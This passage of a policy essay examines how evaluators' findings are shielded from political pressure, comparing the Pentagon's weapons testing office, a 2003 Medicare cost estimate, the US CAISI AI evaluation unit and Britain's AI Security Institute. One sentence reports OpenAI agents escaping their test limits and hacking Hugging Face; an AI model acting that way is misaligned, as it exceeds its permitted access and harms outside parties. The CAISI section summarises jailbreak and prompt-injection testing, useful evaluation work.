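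Hegseth's reason was that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. In November 2025 he argued more broadly that the Pentagon should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in fighting, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This argument has some merit, because soldiers can also die when a weapon they need is still in testing. Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense.

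Critics replied that the order did much more than trim the office. Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist, said the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in President Trump's first term, also thought the office could no longer meet its legal duties. His opinion is harder to dismiss as partisan than criticism from Democrats in Congress.

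Some critics suspected retaliation. Bertrand's *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* reports that in late April 2025 the office had put Golden Dome, the President's planned missile defense system, on its oversight list. Days later the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting. Its representatives seemed surprised that the law required so much of the office's work. A defense official told Bertrand that the administration feared what independent testers might find. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

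The timing is suspicious, but the administration was cutting many other offices that spring, and the officials who described the sequence were anonymous. The Pentagon could have strengthened its case by releasing the internal study that Hegseth said recommended the office's new size. Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but according to Military Times, it had not done so as of May 2026.

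### The office in 2026

DOT&E still produces its yearly report, but it sent the latest edition to Congress on March 13 (DOT&E, 2026), about six weeks after the legal deadline of January 31. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade promises to support Hegseth's plan to buy weapons faster, but also says that the office has kept its "objectivity and independence".

According to FlightGlobal, the report describes a new Navy jamming system as "not suitable for supporting operational missions", mainly because it was unreliable, and records that only one of three tests of a radar-hunting missile succeeded. This is decent evidence that the remaining staff can still be frank about the weapons they examine.

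The greater danger is that nobody examines a weapon at all. The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know. They lost access to the test data for about two months when the contract stopped, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They thought these changes made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. GAO did not identify such a weapon, but unrecorded faults would be hard for an auditor to find.

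Some programs left the oversight list because the Pentagon had finished testing them, cancelled them or merged them with others, so a shorter list does not itself prove harm. But DOT&E removed some programs because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and an understaffed office has an obvious reason to decide that. The Pentagon also disclosed the change poorly. On August 5, 2025, it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the list held 251 programs. Two days later, DOT&E's website showed a list with 94 fewer programs, dated July 31, before the Pentagon gave Warren its figure, according to her office.

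The office also monitors few of the weapons that the Pentagon buys through its faster "middle tier of acquisition" route. As of February 2026, its list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Action officers worried that the services might choose this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

DOT&E has lost standing inside the Pentagon as well. Its deputy directors used to be senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. More junior action officers now do those jobs on top of their own, without supervisory authority. A general who dislikes a test plan can presumably resist these officers more easily.

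By July 31, 2026, the office had taken its yearly reports off its public website. Its new director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, which covered 25 years of unclassified reports, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Terrill reported that a defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is possible, since a machine can quickly combine thousands of harmless details. But the reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary has had time to copy them. The removal hinders American voters and journalists more. POGO, a watchdog group that preserved copies, pointed out that the law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

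Congress has tried to repair some of the damage. In December 2025 it required the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide enough for contracts with outside research centers. The following month lawmakers praised the office in a statement accompanying the defense spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) described the statement as a warning shot but not legally binding. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon was not meeting the new requirements. The Secretary can reply that the amount requested is enough, and the law doesn't name anyone who can overrule him.

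A legal duty to report therefore does not protect an office's budget. Hegseth could reduce what Congress would learn without altering or delaying any finding. The laboratory directors are less exposed to budget cuts because their laboratories also design and maintain the warheads they assess, so a government that cut their funding would damage its own weapons program. An office that only evaluates lacks this protection, since its superiors can cut it and still get their weapons, possibly sooner.

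### The actuary's estimate

In 2003 the Bush administration wanted Congress to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the program's biggest expansion since its creation in 1965. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the final bill would cost $395 billion over ten years. The figure mattered because some conservative Republicans had said they would oppose any bill that cost more than $400 billion.

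Richard Foster, the chief actuary at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had reached higher figures. In June 2003 his office estimated that versions of the bill would cost more than $500 billion. Foster later said that the agency's head, Thomas Scully, had threatened to fire him if he gave Congress such estimates. Scully admitted to journalists that he had blocked at least one estimate that June, according to a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2004).

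The House passed the final bill on November 22, 2003, by 220 votes to 215. Its leaders held the vote open for almost three hours before dawn while they looked for support. The Senate approved the bill three days later, and President Bush signed it in December. Less than two months later, the administration published its own estimate of $534 billion, about 35 percent more than the figure Congress had used.

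The bill would have failed if three House members had changed sides. Foster's estimate might well have persuaded three conservatives to do so, though the leaders might have found other votes or cut the benefits to lower the cost. The actuary's silence plausibly affected the result, unlike the laboratory directors' testimony on the test-ban treaty.

The drug benefit eventually cost less than either Foster's estimate or the lower one Congress had seen. But Congress needed his estimate to see how uncertain the cost was, and members who heard only the lower figure had less reason to question the assumptions behind it. That figure at least came from an office the President did not control, whereas Congress has no weapons laboratory of its own to give it a second opinion on a warhead.

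Since 1997, Congress had allowed the chief actuary to be dismissed only "for cause." That year, members negotiating health legislation also wrote that his office served both the administration and Congress and that its independence was vital, according to California Healthline's *CMS Did Not Violate Law by Barring Medicare Cost Estimates*. These protections didn't help Foster much in June 2003, because disobeying a direct order can be cause for dismissal, and he could have found out whether it was in his case only by risking his job. He kept quiet and stayed in the post until he retired about a decade later.

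### Two legal opinions

When the threat became public in 2004, government lawyers disagreed about whether Scully had broken the law. In April Jack Maskell, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in *Agency Prohibiting a Federal Officer from Providing Accurate Cost Information* that the order appeared to violate "a specific and express prohibition of federal law", though it might not amount to a crime.

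The Justice Department held that Scully could lawfully tell a subordinate to withhold the estimates, and wrote that the Congressional Research Service "was wrong". Its opinion was attached to a report by the health department's inspector general, who also found that the agency had not violated the law. On this view, the actuary worked for the administrator, and the negotiators' statement about his independence was not part of the law they passed.

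GAO reached the opposite conclusion in September. It relied on the inspector general's account of the facts, so the two sides disagreed only about the law. In *Department of Health and Human Services* (2004), GAO held that the department could not lawfully use its appropriation to pay an official who had stopped an employee from giving Congress cost estimates and technical help. GAO therefore concluded that the department should try to recover Scully's salary, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2004). The amount was about half of his $145,600 annual salary, according to California Healthline's *Former CMS Administrator Tom Scully Should Have To Return Half of Salary*.

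### The salary ban

GAO based its opinion on a condition in Congress's annual spending laws. No agency may use the money to pay an official who prevents another federal employee from communicating with Congress about the agency's business. The ban also covers threats and attempts, so Congress can penalize a superior without proving that anyone was fired or that a report never arrived.

The ban is clever partly because the penalty falls on the person who gave the order, not on the agency or the taxpayer. An administrator willing to risk a critical hearing might think harder about repaying half a year's pay. The ban also rests on one of Congress's strongest powers, because the Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

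Its enforcement is much weaker. GAO can declare a payment illegal, but it depends on the executive branch to recover the money. In Scully's case, the Justice Department had already found the order lawful, which gave the health department a reason not to seek repayment. He had also left the government, so nobody could withhold his next paycheck. By September 2004 the House had already voted, so repayment could not have gotten the estimate to members in time.

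GAO (2016) later applied a government-wide version of the ban to housing department officials who had prevented, or tried to prevent, an employee from speaking to Congress. But the ban lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. It also protects federal employees, so it probably doesn't cover the laboratory directors, who work for contractors.

Foster's right to speak was of little use without a remedy he could invoke at once. He needed someone outside the agency who could tell Scully within days to withdraw the threat, or at least a way to deliver the estimate before Scully could punish him. The stockpile law's protection clause has the same weakness because it states no remedy.

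### The constitutional objection

The dispute over Foster was partly about the Constitution, which vests the executive power in the President. The Justice Department has long argued that the President must therefore be able to supervise what subordinates tell Congress. If every expert could bypass their superiors, officials could release unfinished work to win an internal argument, and presidents might stop asking for frank advice. Voters also elect the President, not the actuary, so an administration that answers for a policy has a fair claim to decide how to present it.

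The reply is that Congress cannot write sensible laws or decide how much to spend without information. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that the power to obtain information is an essential part of legislating. Congress also creates the agencies, defines their duties and funds them, so it can make reporting one of those duties. A 1912 law already protects the right of federal employees to give Congress information.

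GAO conceded that some uses of the salary ban might raise constitutional concerns, but it saw none in Foster's case. No court decided whether GAO or the Justice Department was right. GAO's argument seems stronger for an estimate like Foster's, which was a calculation about a bill Congress was debating. The Justice Department would have a better case if Congress demanded a memo advising the President on whether to veto the bill, or a secret whose release could harm the country. Cases that mix analysis and advice are harder, such as an expert's report on a technical danger that also recommends a policy.

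The stockpile law avoids some of the objection because the President sees the directors' reports before Congress does, although the fallback briefing bypasses a president who is late in forwarding them. The testing director's report is more open to the objection because Congress receives it at the same time as the Secretary. But a president's lawyers would find it awkward to argue that an account of how a missile performed is confidential advice.

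### Limits on dismissal

Laws that restrict the President's power to dismiss an official are a separate question, and the Supreme Court has become much less willing to uphold them. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it allowed Congress to protect the members of a regulatory commission from dismissal without cause. In *Seila Law* (2020) it refused to extend that protection to the sole head of a powerful agency. It described only two exceptions to the President's power, one for certain expert commissions and one for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority.

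In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove several commissioners while their lawsuits continued. That December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, where the administration asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Anyone drafting a law in 2026 would be unwise to rely on a fixed term or a "for cause" clause to protect the head of an agency. The exception for lower-ranking officers is a better fit for a technical adviser who issues no rules and commands nobody outside a small office, but even the adviser's protection against removal would probably be challenged.

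A duty to report does not depend on protection from dismissal. The President may dismiss the Pentagon's testing director at any time and owes Congress only an explanation. If the director has already sent the yearly report, the dismissal comes too late to keep it from Congress, but the President can still choose who writes the next one.

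## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Pentagon's testing director has a legal duty to report to Congress, and Medicare's chief actuary has some protection against dismissal. The head of CAISI appears to have neither. Since 2023 the unit has had three names and at least four heads. In June 2026, according to press reports, White House officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

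### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, which develops measurement standards for industry. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and its first budget, of $10 million, followed in March. By December 2024, the institute's consortium had more than 280 members.

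NIST is mainly a scientific agency, so a company could show it an unfinished model without much fear of a fine, but the institute also had no power to demand one. In late 2024, the institute published tests it had run with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had let both institutes examine before release.

The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and changed its mission. According to NIST, it now focuses on "demonstrable risks" and looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. It must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international standards.

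Those last two duties are advocacy, and a unit that promotes American AI abroad has some reason to be lenient when evaluating it.

The name changed again in the fall of 2026, after the President began a campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Homeland Security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a telecommunications failure that had grounded every flight in the country. CAISI's technical documents have also adopted the new term, including its November 24 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). The change shows how quickly a president's preferences can reach the unit's scientific work, although a new word does not distort a measurement.

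### Four heads in three years

The President appoints the director of NIST with the Senate's consent. The head of CAISI needs no Senate confirmation and has no fixed term, so the administration can appoint or remove someone as it likes.

| Head | In office | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | From February 2024 | Left in early 2025, after the change of president |
| Collin Burns | Less than a week in April 2026 | Dismissed |
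| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still in office in November 2026 |

Nobody gave a reason for Fall's departure, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). Burns had hardly had time to publish a finding that anyone could object to. The turnover is therefore good evidence that the job is insecure, though not that anyone retaliated over a particular evaluation. The President has to give Congress a reason for dismissing the Pentagon's testing director, but not for dismissing Burns.

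Another weakness of the present arrangement is that CAISI's acting head, Raman, also supervises the evaluators. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Raman is also the director of NIST. A rule requiring NIST's director to pass on the evaluators' report unaltered would achieve little while the same person signs the report.

### Ten million dollars

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, the same as in 2024, although it now has more companies to deal with and more capable models to test. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company that lobbies for the agency that evaluates it may want better testing, or it may prefer a friendly voluntary evaluator to a regulator.

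Pay is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that new PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times as much. CAISI's staff could therefore get their biggest raises by moving to the companies whose models they test, which gives anyone hoping to make that move a reason to soften criticism of those models.

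The federation wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new laboratory run by a contractor, as Los Alamos and Sandia are. The laboratory could publish research and pay its staff more than the civil service does. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As an example of a larger one, the federation cites a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

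A contractor-run laboratory would have more scientists and some distance from the Commerce secretary, but the contractor would still need the Commerce Department to renew its contract. Copying only the nuclear laboratories' contracts would leave out their directors' legal protections, which are the stronger part of the arrangement.

### Testing by permission

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). It has published far fewer reports. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover joint research and tests after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

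The companies agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would hide. Carvao reported that CAISI's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered weaknesses that the companies later fixed. This benefit to the companies is probably the main reason the voluntary system continues.

A CAISI finding can also affect a company's sales to the government. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, evaluate AI products during purchasing. A company with a bad result would then have a reason to complain to CAISI's superiors.

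Supporters and critics of these tests disagree about how much power the government should have over a model's release. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation could move "at the speed of Washington". Janet Vestal Kelly, of the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, thought vetting models could protect children and jobs. Carvao accepted the case for testing but thought it would be risky without legal limits, deadlines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference. He pointed to China, where public AI services must pass security assessments under a system that also controls information.

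His last worry applies to damaging reports as well as flattering ones. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". An official in such a dispute might want a damaging finding about one company as much as a reassuring one about another. Evaluators need protection from pressure for either kind of finding, just as the nuclear directors are protected when a president wants them to say that a test is necessary.

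### What an evaluation contains

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the unit works. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for mistakes. It accessed the American models through their developers' cloud services, with some safeguards switched off for the capability tests.

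| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws in browser software into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

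CAISI combined its test results into an overall estimate and judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, both overall and in hacking.

GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by about 36 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. In NIST's published results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gaps were 7 and 34 points. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference between the tests. The tests also measure different skills, which may explain the rest.

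A private test is harder to game, but outsiders cannot check it. Readers of CAISI's most revealing software result therefore have to trust the people who ran the test, much as a president has to trust a laboratory director's account of secret data. The evaluators' honesty matters even when they publish their results.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that asked it to develop an attack without mentioning a bad purpose. None of 31 publicly known methods hijacked it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI warned that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so such tests show only the minimum that a determined user could get from it.

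NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, when CAISI finished the work, but CAISI did not release it until July 17. The text gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17, 2026", so somebody edited the document during those nine days. Updating a market value is harmless, but the public has no earlier version to compare and cannot tell whether anything else changed.

### Was the DeepSeek report political?

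The evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 caused more suspicion. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to hijack and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

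NIST announced the evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted", according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

There are fair reasons to call this political. The announcement listed lower "adoption" among DeepSeek's shortcomings, though popularity has little to do with safety, and it also described the fast growth in DeepSeek's use as a concern. A test built around the Chinese government's claims was unlikely to embarrass an American company. Lutnick's department promotes American exports, so he had a commercial reason to want this result.

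But none of this makes the measurements wrong. A business that gives an AI model access to its email needs to know whether strangers can take control of the model. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so other researchers could repeat many of the tests. CAISI also gave Chinese models credit in later reports when they did well. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics test, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent.

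CAISI also has a practical reason to write about Chinese models. It can download them without asking anyone, whereas its access to an unreleased American model depends on a company that may object to publicity. Even so, the public learns the most about the models over which the administration and American companies have the least reason to protest.

Politics seems to have influenced mainly the choice of questions and how the results were presented, not the scores. The unaltered-transmission rule would have protected the scores and required Lutnick to put his warning alongside the report, but it would not have stopped him from choosing which country's models to test or writing the headline.

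### Two instructions in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which describes a policy of working with the private sector to protect information systems (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for a framework under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its wider release.

The order also created a second testing system. According to a June 26 letter to the White House from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must set up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' hacking ability (Budd 2026). They also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the order. The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

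The instruction to stop publishing was separate, and no official text of it is public. The Wall Street Journal reported it on June 9, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. The officials worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

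CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies, but some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. The dispute was partly about who would run the tests. A publication ban weakens an office in such a dispute because most people know what it does from its reports.

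CAISI's later publications suggest that the pause had exceptions or mainly covered American models. CAISI released the GLM-5.2 assessment in July, and six days later published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment included Mythos Preview's hacking scores, although fear of Mythos's capabilities had helped prompt the pause. If it was safe to publish those scores in a comparison table in July, it is hard to see why every report on an American model had to stop in June.

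The government has remained secretive about the rest. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

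CAISI still publishes methods, such as the November draft on uplift, and some of its work reaches the public through companies. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of dangerous chemistry abilities that came out of a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other people can use a published method to run their own tests, but they can't learn from it what the government found when it tested a model that nobody else had seen.

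### Secrecy and publication

Hackers can use a good evaluation of models' hacking ability to choose a model and learn which tasks it does well. If the evaluation describes a way around the safeguards, they may use it before the company fixes the flaw. A rival government could use the scores to judge how far behind it is. Test questions also lose their value once developers can train on them.

The NSA knows a great deal about weaknesses in real networks, so unlike CAISI, it can assess whether a model could exploit them, though only in secret. Companies may also show more to an agency that promises confidentiality. Budd wanted CAISI to publish, but he accepted much of this argument. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign states could steal American technology or corrupt the data that AI systems use.

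He argued for publication on the grounds that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Road safety offers a precedent, since federal researchers crash-test cars and publish the results. Buyers of AI models can rarely run equivalent tests themselves.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Under the executive order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that no qualified outsider could catch an error. It proposed that federally funded research centers, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. This would address the objection about errors without making anything public.

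It would not address distrust of the administration itself. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the government had gutted agencies and was susceptible to outside interests, which undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. Secrecy requires more trust than publication does, so it is a harder policy for a government with that reputation.

The argument for secrecy is strongest before a model's release, when attackers cannot yet use it and the company still has time to fix problems. It becomes much weaker after release, because a capable attacker can buy access and experiment. Delaying a report until release and leaving out the dangerous details would address most of the security concerns. Carvao similarly recommended that Congress require public reporting at a suitable level of abstraction.

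The nuclear directors' reports are entirely secret, but the law still requires that they go to Congress. Officials who want to hide a model's hacking abilities from criminals have given no reason to hide them from members of Congress with the right clearances. A defender of the June instructions could accept every argument for secrecy and still support a classified report to the intelligence and commerce committees.

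### The President's task force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

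The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force agreed at its first official meeting to commission the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to write a report on risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

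CAISI already works on the first two of these subjects, so its tests would be obvious evidence for the report. But if the council uses them, the findings will pass through two bodies before they reach the President, and each can choose what to include. Bessent also helps run the classified benchmarking system that some officials see as CAISI's competitor, so he may have to weigh evidence from a unit whose work his own group is taking over.

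The task force could also help CAISI by drawing the President's attention to its subject. But officials have asked CAISI's staff to report to the White House only informally, which is risky because an informal briefing leaves no text that anyone can compare with what the President later hears. A nuclear director, by contrast, writes and signs a document and knows who must receive it.

### What protects a finding now

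No law requires CAISI's superiors to pass on its evaluations unaltered, sets a deadline for sending them to Congress, or forbids punishing its director over a result. The administration created and renamed the unit without an act of Congress defining its duties. It could presumably close or merge the unit the same way, subject to any conditions Congress places on its funding.

Two general laws help a little because CAISI's staff are federal employees. One is the 1912 law on giving information to Congress, and the other bans paying officials who block such communications. But neither law got the Medicare actuary's estimate to Congress before the vote.

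Since 2012, whistleblower law has also protected federal employees who reveal the censorship of technical information, but only if they reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law, amounts to serious mismanagement of public affairs or creates a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Removing a paragraph about a model's ability to help make a virus might well meet that test, but replacing "poor" with "mixed" in a summary probably would not.

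Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authority, and the whistleblower protection for public statements does not cover classified information. If more of CAISI's work moves into the NSA's system, its staff can safely tell fewer people about it.

Journalists and others can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified records, confidential business information and many internal drafts. Together, these exemptions could cover most of an evaluation of an unreleased model. A requester might eventually obtain the final report but not the earlier draft that would show whether it had been changed.

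### What the bills would change

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers that used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model would have to take part. Those that refused could not release the model, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

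This would solve CAISI's biggest practical problem, because a company could no longer end an evaluation by withdrawing consent. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. Staff at its laboratories also know how to handle secrets, which would make it easier to combine evidence like the NSA's with a scientific assessment.

The bill does less to protect the evaluators' findings. The developer would receive a formal report on how its model performed. The Energy secretary would write a plan for federal oversight, based on what the program had learned, and send it to Congress with yearly updates. But the bill as introduced has no rule against softening the evaluators' conclusions in that plan, and it doesn't provide for a separate report from evaluators who disagree.

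The nuclear directors' protections would not fill this gap even if their laboratories did the testing, because the protection clause covers only views on nuclear weapons and the facilities that support them. The clause would protect the director of Los Alamos for telling Congress that a warhead was unreliable, but not for telling it that an AI model was dangerous. One sentence in the bill could extend the clause to AI evaluations.

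Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a license and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because its wording was "not precise enough".

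A court hearing would give evaluators some protection they now lack. Lawyers could question them under oath, and a judge could ask to see the original results if officials had summarized them misleadingly. But this would help only if the government sued. Officials who preferred to let a model go on sale could ignore a finding and decline to sue, and no judge would examine it. Congress would most need to hear directly from the evaluator in that case.

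## Britain's AI Security Institute and evaluators working inside AI companies

White House officials could tell CAISI to pause its reports because no law required it to publish them. No law requires UK AISI to publish either, but British ministers have so far let it do so. Other evaluators work inside AI companies under contracts that let them publish their findings. Both arrangements were quick to set up because neither needed legislation.

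### A government team without a statute

The British government set up the institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. It describes itself as the world's largest government team doing this research. Ministers created it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without an act of Parliament, so it is a team of officials and not an independent regulator.

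In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged the AI Security Institute's parent department with the business department (Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026)). Ministers who promote trade and investment have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. The institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)). This tie to the center of government gives evaluators easy access to policymakers, but it could also make it awkward to publish a result that undercuts government policy.

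Ministers make the final decision on what the institute publishes, because British civil servants act on their authority. Under long-standing government guidance, civil servants who testify to a parliamentary committee also speak on behalf of their ministers. The American protection clause, by contrast, lets a laboratory director give Congress a view that the Secretary rejects. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to be honest and objective, so a minister could not properly order them to invent a result, though the minister could decide not to release one.

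On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day, though he could have kept it private. By comparison, an American laboratory director's letter may take more than three months to reach Congress, and the public never sees it.

Ministers can make a finding sound better without changing the report. When the institute's trends report came out, the UK government's announcement called the gap in jailbreaking effort between two models "a roughly 40-fold improvement" and said that "huge strides are being made". The announcement was more optimistic than the report but not dishonest, since it also said that testers could still get around every system's safeguards. Both documents are public, so anyone can compare them.

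### The new name and the old criticisms

In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics thought bias deserved attention too. A defender could reply that the institute had always concentrated on severe risks and that a small team has to choose. It still tests whether models could escape human control, so the change was narrower than the name suggests. But ministers had ruled out a subject simply by announcing it, and they would have no findings to suppress if nobody studied it.

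The institute's closeness to the companies is a more serious worry. In a written parliamentary answer (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026), the government said the institute "maintains strong relationships with frontier AI developers, including Anthropic". The government sees this as a strength, because the institute gets to test models before release and companies use the results to improve their safeguards. Companies might show less to a regulator that could fine them, but the institute, like CAISI, could lose its access by offending a company.

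In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. That conflict shows how easily people move between the government and AI companies, though it does not directly involve the institute. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.

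Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. So far, its findings have probably suited the government. Burnham has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, and worrying test results help him argue for that. A finding that embarrassed a company about to invest in Britain, or suggested that the Prime Minister had exaggerated the danger, would be a harder test of the custom.

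### When the model suspects a test

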